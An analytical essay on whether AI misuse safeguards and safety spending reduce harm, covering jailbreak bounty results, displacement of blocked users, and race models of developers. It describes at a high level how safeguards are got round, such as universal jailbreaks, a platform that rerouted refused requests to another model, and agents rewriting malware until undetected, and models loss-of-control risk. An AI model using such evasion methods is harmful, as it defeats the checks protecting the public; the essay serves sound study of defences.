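The protection also added about 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, and it refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, or 3,800 requests in every million, most of them presumably innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a successor that needed much less computing and refused 0.05 per cent, or 500 in a million. Such reductions can affect misuse too, because a developer is more likely to leave a safeguard switched on for everybody if it uses little computing and refuses few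 ordinary requests.

Cunningham and colleagues, all of Anthropic, measured robustness by paying testers to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called an attack high-risk if it extracted answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million queries |
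|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer designs roughly halved the rate, but some counts were as low as two, so much of the difference could be due to chance. The final system, which combined the two-stage design with further improvements, did better than any of these. Over more than 1,700 hours, no attack on it produced answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's.

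The paper qualifies that record in a footnote. The paid testers had not found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testers find a jailbreak therefore depends on who they are, and a well-funded intelligence service would probably try harder than the paid testers did.

An attacker who gets past the filters may still get worse answers from the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3 per cent when the researchers used one method that had beaten the older classifiers, and to 49 per cent when they used another. Guessing would score 25 per cent, because each question has four possible answers, so the first method removed about 85 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing and the second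 removed about half. The researchers found this gap worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

### How long an expert needs

Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks a tester includes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how long its testers, posing as attackers, need to defeat a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

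AISI's experts nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. They found another in 2026 for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, that jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied for the test.

Discovering a method of bypassing the safeguards took seven hours of expert work, which would put off many people, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But once somebody publishes a method that works, the next person may need only minutes, as with the older system. The protection lasts only if the developer finds published methods quickly and blocks them. The developer of an open-weight model (one whose parameters are published, so that anyone can run or alter it) can't do this, because the copies are on other people's computers. Users of such a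 model can also switch off any outside filters and cheaply remove its trained tendency to refuse.

The strength of safeguards varied widely, even among closed models. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Safeguards were usually much weaker outside biology. For example, xAI restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people only in January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised images. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public attack competition, general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

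These findings support the claim that safety investment makes a developer's own models more robust, because they suggest that robustness doesn't come automatically with better models. But since robustness varies between models, a person who fails to misuse a well-defended model can easily switch to a poorly defended one.

### Why most novices noticed no barrier

In 2026, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, and researchers from SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley studied what people without biology training could do with AI. The novices, who had backgrounds in other sciences or the humanities, worked through ten computer-based tasks, such as solving problems in virology experiments and designing plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering). Tasks lasted up to 13 hours. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had several leading AI models.

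Novices with the models did better than the internet-only group on nearly all the tasks, and beat trained experts on several. They were about four times as accurate as the internet-only group across the tasks, by the study's estimate. Nearly 90 per cent reported that safeguards had not meaningfully hindered them from getting the information they needed.

That finding can be consistent with a classifier that stops all but a few per cent of attacks, because the two results measure different things. The classifiers target a narrow band of content about weapons. The study's tasks were dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine as well as weapons, and much of that knowledge lies outside the band. Developers deliberately leave it available because biologists need it. Participants could also switch to another model if one refused, so the experiment included a small amount of displacement.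 The study also relied on participants' own impressions, which cannot show whether a model gave a less useful answer without indicating that it had.

The result is therefore weak evidence about requests for help with an actual weapon, but much stronger evidence that refusals leave most of the related expertise available. It is also much stronger evidence that a developer can't use how often its filters trigger to infer how much help people are getting.

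### The arithmetic of displacement

The net effect of a safeguard depends on what happens to the people it blocks. Suppose there are *N* attempts at misuse and the safeguard blocks a share *b* of them. Of the blocked attempts, a share *s* switch to a substitute, which is *e* times as effective as the original. Measured in attempts with the original model, the remaining harm is

*N* × [(1 − *b*) + *b* × *s* × *e*]

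and harm has fallen by the proportion *b* × (1 − *s* × *e*).

If a safeguard blocks 90 per cent of 1,000 attempts at misuse, 100 get through. If 60 per cent of the 900 blocked attempts are made again with a substitute that is half as effective, those 540 do as much harm as 270 would have done with the original model. Total harm is then equal to that of 370 original attempts, down from 1,000, a fall of 63 per cent. The developer's own records still show a fall of 90 per cent, because they don't cover misuse of somebody else's product.

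The table shows how much the result varies when the block rate stays at 90 per cent.

| Share of blocked attempts that switch | Substitute 20% as effective | Substitute 50% as effective | Substitute equally effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 81% | 72% |
| 60% | 79% | 63% | 36% |
| 100% | 72% | 45% | 0% |

Safeguards merely relocate harm only in the bottom right corner, where every blocked person persists and finds an equally good alternative. If the alternative is better, total harm rises. That could happen when a misuser leaves a monitored service for a private copy of an open-weight model, which may be weaker but is unmonitored.

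The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but if safeguards have a reputation for working, some people will never try. If this discourages a tenth of the 1,000, the remaining harm falls from 370 to 333.

### Where blocked users went

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and provides unusual evidence of what people do after a refusal. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

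The platform's operators treated Claude's refusals as a fault in their product. They built a system that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model, and a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other companies affected, but the operators regained access within days. Because the system switched models automatically, *s* was close to 1 for the requests it caught. Nobody has published an estimate of *e*, the value of the competitor's help. Anthropic claims that the scientists' work could support a weapon, but not that they intended harm.

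Another case from the same month looks much better for safeguards. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. According to Anthropic, its classifiers kept the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest models and have lighter safeguards. The company judged that they gave mostly clerical help, which made them a poor substitute for stronger models. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its safeguards worked.

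Other offenders combined several sources of AI access. A Chinese defence researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished product ran on local models, so banning him ended the design work but left the platform in operation. For a month, a French-speaking hacktivist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his activity looked like theirs. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report also described offenders who used several companies' models for different parts of one operation.

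Some people settled for doing less harm when a model refused a request. The Russian operator of a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. He kept using Claude for the campaign, but without the most dangerous part.

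Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but so may limited access, since the Mythos models aren't available to the general public. The cases Anthropic detects may also differ from those it misses.

A threat report cannot establish the value of *s*, however many cases it contains. Anthropic can observe people who return to Claude or keep using it for part of their work, but it cannot distinguish someone who gave up after a refusal from someone who moved entirely to an open-weight model, because both stop using Claude. The company also says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, which probably overrepresents determined people. Developers could learn more by comparing records. In one case, a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender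 on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign that was using Claude to imitate grassroots opinion.

### How far behind the substitutes are

An open-weight model is the obvious substitute for anyone who wants to avoid safeguards altogether. The UK AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in late 2025, and said it had narrowed over two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests of general ability, and neither measures how useful the models are for crime.

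The lag affects *e*. AISI estimated at the time that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leading model can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long. If progress speeds up and the lag in months stays the same, the gap in task length widens. Task length is only a rough guide to harm, though, because a criminal whose attack requires only last year's abilities can carry it out just as well with last year's model.

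A frontier developer's safeguard can therefore limit access to a capability only temporarily. Some months after the closed model acquires the capability, an open model can do the same thing without the safeguard. AISI adds that the cost of building a model with a given level of capability has fallen quickly, so more and more organisations can build one.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, may shorten the lag. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, which has published the parameters of many of its Qwen models, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic also reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model towards dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges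 hardly touch on those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but distillation would work the same way for any developer. A developer that spends heavily on refusals and little on preventing copying may therefore be helping to build the model that misusers turn to instead.

### What thieves do when stealing gets harder

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades and have generally found less of it than sceptics expected. In 1980, West German police began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, so a thief who came across a motorcycle but had no helmet with him would be conspicuous riding it away. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott reported in 1989 that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Meanwhile, car thefts rose by about 6,000 and bicycle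 thefts fell. Even if displaced motorcycle thieves committed all the extra car thefts, they replaced only about 6 per cent of the motorcycle thefts that had disappeared.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better lighting, locks and cameras. They found displacement of crime in 26 per cent of the 574 observations in which researchers had looked for side effects. In 27 per cent they found the opposite, with crime also falling in places or for targets that the measure did not cover. Where the data allowed an overall calculation, the measures usually prevented more crime than they displaced.

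One reason for spillover is that offenders don't know which targets are protected. In 1998, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied an extreme case, LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. Nothing on the car reveals that it has one. Thieves who see a steering lock may move on to the next car, but thieves who know that some cars carry a hidden tracker have to worry about all of them. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks installed in a high-crime city centre prevented about one car theft a year. The buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit, since most of the prevented thefts would have been of other people's cars.

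Thieves who know which cars carry trackers can steal other cars instead. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro studied a programme in Mexico that fitted LoJack to all new cars of certain Ford models in some states. Thefts of those models fell by about half in those states, but some of the thefts moved to the same models in states without the programme.

An AI model's refusal is like the steering lock, because the user sees it at once and knows to go elsewhere. Hidden measures would be closer to LoJack. A developer could let a suspicious conversation continue while staff investigate, or share warning signs with other companies so that an offender cannot tell which of them will recognise him. Scale Labs makes a more drastic proposal, to give plausible but wrong answers to the riskiest questions. A misuser who doesn't know he has been blocked has no reason to switch. But the wrong answers would also mislead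 a legitimate scientist whom the system had misjudged, and users who knew about the practice would have less reason to trust any answer.

Ayres and Levitt's result also implies that developers will invest too little in hidden detection. If criminals grow wary of every model because one company might be watching, that company's rivals share the benefit without paying for the detection.

The comparison with street crime has limits. Many thieves are opportunists, and moving to another neighbourhood takes time and local knowledge. Changing AI models takes minutes, and the chikungunya platform did it automatically. A teenager idly curious about malware may give up, as the West German motorcycle thieves did, but a state-backed team will not. Displacement is therefore probably low when measured by the number of people involved and much higher when measured by the harm they could do.

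### Defending the target instead of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model can't see. A fraudulent email may look exactly like a marketing email until the criminal adds a malicious link or attachment. A developer that makes its model refuse to write all such emails blocks honest customers, while the criminal can write the text himself or use another model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the defence placed where attacks arrive, in email scanners, browsers that warn about malicious sites, and secure software. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, and even if he used none, so they also protect against people who switched models to avoid a safeguard.

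Much in Anthropic's own cases supports this. A network of fake dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. In biology, Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both permit beneficial work and prevent harmful work when nobody can reliably identify the user's intent. Propagandists had more trouble attracting attention than producing text. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda it uncovered drew little or no genuine attention. One French company published at least 8,913 articles through about 70 fake news sites, and hardly anyone seems to have reacted.

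Anthropic also accepts that a model cannot judge intent from a request, but it concludes that the developer can find out who is asking. It wants to offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to verified users, so the safeguard would limit which model a person can use rather than what the model answers.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that safeguards give defenders time to adapt. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse and that developers are unlikely to protect every model that reaches a given level of capability. But it argues that strong safeguards on the leading models still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability and most attackers cannot yet use it.

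Suppose a new capability would lead to 10 serious attacks a month, and that unprotected models will match it in six months. Safeguards that hold until then prevent 60 attacks. If defenders do nothing during those six months, attacks then run at 10 a month, and the benefit stops growing. If they fix half of the weaknesses attackers would have used, attacks run at 5 a month instead, which prevents another 60 every year. Most of the delay's long-term value therefore comes from the repairs.

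The evidence that defenders make good use of extra time is mixed at best. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, which security staff have known how to counter for years. A few more months would probably make little difference to organisations with these weaknesses, unless AI also makes the repairs cheaper.

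Attackers also adapt to downstream defences. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Each new detection used to create work for attackers, and automation greatly reduces that work. Defences that rely on recognising known attacks may therefore weaken at the same time as the safeguards on the models. Fixing the underlying flaw works better, because rewriting the attack does not reopen it.

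How much a developer should spend on safeguards depends on the type of harm. Email providers can update a filter in hours, so blocking a model from helping with email abuse adds little. Nobody can produce and distribute a vaccine that quickly, and a pandemic cannot be undone. Delaying a misuser by six months is worth far more when the threat is a pandemic, provided that the model would have helped them.

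### When there is little uplift to remove

Uplift is how much a model's help increases a person's ability to cause harm. A safeguard can remove only this uplift, because a person without the model's help still has the internet, textbooks and their existing skills.

The largest laboratory test of whether AI models help novices with virology is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that imitate the steps needed to create a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with the models completed the core steps (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). That difference is too small to show that the models hindered novices, but the trial also gave no sign that the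 models made them competent virologists.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

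These estimates imply a limit on how much a safeguard can reduce harm. If a model multiplies success by *u*, a blocked person who continues with only the internet is 1/*u* times as effective as they would be with the model. Unless some people give up, even a safeguard that blocks everyone reduces harm by at most 1 − 1/*u*.

| Estimated uplift (*u*) | Largest possible fall in harm |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% |
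| 1.4 (laboratory trial, central estimate) | 29% |
| 2.62 (laboratory trial, top of range) | 62% |
| 4.16 (Scale study, computer-based tasks) | 76% |

The difference between the laboratory and the computer-based tasks is plausible, because a model can supply answers but cannot do the laboratory work. The bottom row measures accuracy on test questions, so it overstates what a safeguard could achieve against a person who must also do that work. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. A safeguard that could have removed almost no uplift in 2025 may remove a good deal now, and a developer that waited for proof of uplift before building one would have started late.

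Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Anthropic reported in its late 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction exercise with the model as with the internet alone. If the same were true in the laboratory, a safeguard could prevent up to half the harm such people might do. But they are also best able to recognise a wrong answer, find another model or manage without one.

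## Do developers give back the safety gain by moving faster?

Safety work that makes models misbehave less often can also lead a developer to connect them to more systems, monitor them less closely and start training the next one sooner. This is called risk compensation. If the developer does enough of it, its safety spending speeds up development without reducing risk.

### From drivers to developers

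The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the late 1960s the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not lowered the road death rate. He also found some evidence that accidents had become more frequent and that pedestrians made up a larger share of deaths, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks. Later research has found more benefit from seat belts. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that American seat belt laws had saved lives, and they found no significant evidence of more dangerous driving.

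James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, reviewed the evidence on risk compensation in *Risky Business* (2000). He concluded that people are likely to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk when they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk, and they are free to do so.

AI developers meet these conditions more fully than drivers do. Their own staff build the safeguards and measure their effect. They can sell a better-behaved model to more customers, they gain a great deal from being first, and few rules limit their speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to controls and audits but not to any particular pace of development.

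Developers have more reason to hurry when a safety measure also makes their models easier to sell. A training method that makes an agent reliable enough for banks to use gives the developer a new market, whereas running tests on a closed network makes the tests safer but doesn't make the next model easier to sell.

### Why a breakthrough can leave risk unchanged

In 2022, the political scientist Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model of this problem, which they called the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it by asking how a hypothetical outcome could happen: researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems follow human values, and every company learns how to do it, but several years later the systems on sale are just as risky as before.

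Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out a closely related model in full. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and all of them choose at the same time. If a developer puts *C* units into performance and *D* units into safety, it gets

*p* = *B* × *C*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *D*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

Here *p* is performance, *s* is safety, and the other letters are constants. When *θ* is above zero, a more capable system needs more safety work to stay equally safe.

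A developer's chance of winning the race is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Its chance of not causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), so *s* = 4 gives an 80 per cent chance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

The full model needs a computer to solve, but a simpler version can be worked out by hand. Suppose two developers each choose only a performance level, and every unit of performance adds an amount *c* to the total hazard. A disaster cancels the prize and has no other cost. The first developer's expected share of the prize is then

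e^(−*c*(*p*₁ + *p*₂)) × *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂)

The first part is the chance that no disaster happens, and the second is the chance of winning. When both developers have performance *p*, one more unit of performance by either developer cuts the first part by a proportion *c* and raises that developer's second part by a proportion 1/(2*p*). Each developer keeps adding performance until these proportions are equal, at *p* = 1/(2*c*). The total hazard is then *c* × 2*p* = 1, so the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, whatever the value of *c*.

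| Danger per unit of performance (*c*) | Performance each developer chooses | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if performance cannot exceed 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.025 | 20 | 63% | 45% |
| 0.0125 | 40 | 63% | 26% |

A breakthrough that halves the danger leads both developers to double their performance, which returns the risk to its original level. Each developer still has an even chance of winning.

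The last column shows what happens when developers reach a limit on performance, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. A developer at the boundary cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so it keeps the whole safety gain. Safety research therefore reliably reduces the risk from reckless companies, which already run at the boundary. Companies that are somewhat careful have held some performance back, and a small safety improvement may lead them to use it.

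The safety gain cancels out exactly in this example because of the formula and because developers can double their performance at no cost. Modeling Cooperation notes that compensation usually erodes only part of a safety gain, though competition makes complete erosion more likely. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk, but the group considers those versions highly unlikely to apply in practice.

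### When cheaper computing helps

Cheaper computing lets developers buy more safety and more performance. Jensen and colleagues found that for two identical developers, it makes disaster less likely only if *θ* is less than *α*/*β*. This means the extra computing must improve safety enough to outweigh the added danger from better performance.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the computing it puts into each use. Its safety, *s*, is then multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *s* starts at 4 and *θ* is 0.5, the developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 83 per cent. If *θ* is 1.5, the chance falls to 77 per cent despite the doubled safety effort. Nobody has measured *θ* for the most advanced models.

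In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the chance of disaster as small as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm by making the race closer or faster. Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often lowers safety. They defined safety-consciousness as believing that safety is expensive to achieve.

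### When compensation more than cancels a gain

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, found conditions under which a safety improvement makes things worse. In the model, two rival states race to use a new military technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time. At any point, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A disaster harms both states. Enmity measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster.

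In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and the weaker version carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version's risk is above about 20 per cent, the safest stable outcome is for neither state to use it. They wait, or use the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17 per cent, both states use it at every stage. Research that cuts the powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore raises the risk of a typical attempt from 5 to 16 per cent.

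Further improvement helps, because the states are already using the most powerful version and have nothing riskier to switch to. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the temptation it creates. They do not recommend this in general, because bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case any improvement reduces the risk.

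This reversal can happen only when safety concerns alone are keeping a technology out of use, as is the case for some AI releases. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, and a modest improvement might have been enough to put it on sale. The danger of a reversal is much smaller for a model that is already on sale.

### Gan's model of three racing developers

How large might the effect be? Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers the most detailed numbers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Its hazard at any moment is

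*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *g*) × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the monthly danger from a model of the current capability being in use. The second is the danger of training stronger models, where *g* is the speed at which capability rises and *k* is the danger of each unit gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts both dangers by almost two-thirds at every later level of capability (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36).

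Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Slowing down has two opposing effects. Developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to danger at that level. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is about four times as large as the second.

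The inputs are assumed rather than measured. In the main scenario, three developers working at full speed finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan took these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each developer puts 50 per cent of its computing into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety and the rest into serving customers. Total computing doubles every six months.

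Each developer gains from finishing early because it prefers money sooner and because a lead improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe would wipe out all three companies, but each considers only its own loss when it chooses its speed.

As a result, a developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the three developers chose a single speed together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. The prize accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference. The risk also rises with the number of developers, even if the danger of any shared speed is held constant. Two developers would put 11 per cent of their computing into capability and face a 53 per cent risk, while four would put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk.

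### How much of the gain they give back

Gan then changed one thing at a time and recalculated what the developers would do.

| Change | Computing spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive, speed unchanged | 50% | 63% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive, developers respond | 61% | 66% |
| Every developer has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
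| One developer almost stops capability work | 35% (the other two) | 57% |
| All three almost stop capability work | 0.06% | 6% |

More productive safety research would lower the risk by 12 percentage points if developers kept the same pace. But they respond by putting more computing into capability, which cancels about 3 of those points. Across the larger improvements that Gan tested, this response cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

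An outsider watching release dates could easily miss the speedup. By Gan's formulas, the period shortens only from 18 months to about 17 when safety research is 1.25 times as productive.

Raising the safety share to 25 per cent has a similar result. Gan's formulas imply that risk would fall to about 46 per cent if developers kept to their old speed. Instead, they put all the computing not reserved for safety into capability, leaving none for customers, and risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. That is still nearly three-quarters of the reduction they would get at their old speed. So in this model safety spending reduces total harm even when developers race hard.

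In Gan's model, one developer acting alone reduces risk much less than all three acting together. When one almost stops capability work, the other two slow down somewhat, but risk falls only to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was a far smaller step than the near-stop Gan modelled.

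For comparison, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studied a developer without rivals. The developer moved computing power from customers to safety, most of it early, and kept its capability work on schedule. The risk fell from 75 to 51 per cent, and the developer kept the whole gain because nobody sped up in response.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan assumed that developers race at 50 per cent, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed to make that choice worthwhile. The large role of the prize therefore follows mostly from this assumption. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, 50 per cent is not a stable choice, however strongly or weakly the prize rewards speed.

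The model also leaves a lot out. Developers choose one speed for the whole period, so they can't slow down after a frightening incident or speed up when they see a rival's lead. Gan sets their safety share for them. They earn nothing from customers during the period, and the danger ends when the period does. Gan lists most of these limits and describes the calibration as illustrative. The productivity of safety research also remains very uncertain.

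The results depend heavily on the 75 per cent figure. Gan calls it the upper end of a range and also tried 25 per cent, the probability a group of forecasters gave in 2022 to a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but not for a race at full speed. At 25 per cent, a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 per cent. Removing the prize while developers still ignored each other's losses would close 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main scenario. If developers already took full account of the danger they created, removing the prize would close only 20 per cent of the gap.

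Below about 12 per cent, the model no longer explains why developers race at the assumed speed, because they would go faster than that even without a prize. Gan reports the experiments with more productive and more plentiful safety research only for the 75 per cent scenario. The finding that developers give back roughly a quarter to a third of the safety gain therefore applies to a very dangerous race, and the fraction could be quite different in a milder one.

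### How one developer's risk adds to the rest

The total risk depends on how the developers' separate risks combine. In Gan's model the hazards add up, so with three developers

*P* = 1 − e^(−(*H*₁ + *H*₂ + *H*₃))

If three equal developers together create a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, their combined hazard is about 1.39, or 0.46 each. If one removes its hazard entirely, 0.92 remains, and the probability of catastrophe is still 60 per cent. Gan's figure for one developer's restraint is slightly lower, at 57 per cent, because the other two slow down.

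Each of the three developers alone would have a 37 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is 75 per cent, less than the sum of the three, because more than one of them could cause a catastrophe. When the total is this high, much of one developer's effort goes to preventing a catastrophe that another would have caused anyway. At a total of 25 per cent there is less overlap, and removing one developer's hazard lowers the risk to about 17 per cent. A developer responsible for half the combined hazard could reduce the risk by more than in either example. If it became perfectly safe, a total of 75 per cent would fall to 50.

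Safety sometimes depends on the least careful party. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch doesn't help. Misuse can work the same way when someone blocked by one developer switches to the model with the weakest safeguards.

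Jensen and colleagues also considered a case where only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A careful developer then makes a disaster less likely by winning. The table compares the three cases, starting from the same total risk. In the middle row, each developer has an equal chance of winning.

| How risks combine | Three equal developers | After one becomes perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|
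| Hazards add | 75% | 60% |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | 75% | 50% |
| The least careful developer sets the risk | 75% | 75% |

Accidents during testing or internal use seem closest to the first row, since any developer can have one whether or not it leads. The middle row supports the argument that careful companies should stay in the lead, but only if trailing companies' models are harmless. The accidents of 2026 happened at several companies at once, which counts against that assumption.

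The situation in the bottom row is better than it looks. Hirshleifer pointed out that people on the island have a good reason to match their neighbours, because an owner who lets his stretch of the dike fall below the rest floods everyone, including himself. That incentive is weaker for an AI developer, which may lose little when someone misuses its model to harm a stranger.

### Developers and the firms that build on them

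Most users reach an AI model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot or a medical screening tool. The model's developer and the company that adapts it can both invest in safety, and each can leave the work to the other.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed how a safety rule can make this worse. In their basic model, a developer first invests in a system's safety, and a downstream firm then adds more. Revenue rises with the system's final level of safety, and the two companies split that revenue in proportions agreed in advance.

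Suppose a developer and a downstream firm both add safety to a product. Revenue equals the product's total safety, the two companies split that revenue evenly, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rules, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875. Now a regulator requires the downstream firm, but not the developer, to deliver a product with at least 0.40. The developer can add nothing and leave the downstream firm to supply all 0.40, so the rule lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer then earns 0.20, more than before, while the downstream firm earns only 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

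Laufer and colleagues proved that in this basic model, however the companies divide revenue, some weak rule on the downstream firm backfires, unless one company takes all the revenue. A rule does not backfire if it sets the minimum safety level at or above what the companies would have reached without it.

Rules on both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires 0.50 of safety from the developer and 1.00 from the finished product, each company adds 0.50 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles and both companies earn more. They could agree to these amounts without a rule, but each would be tempted to add less once the other had committed. The rule makes their promises believable, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

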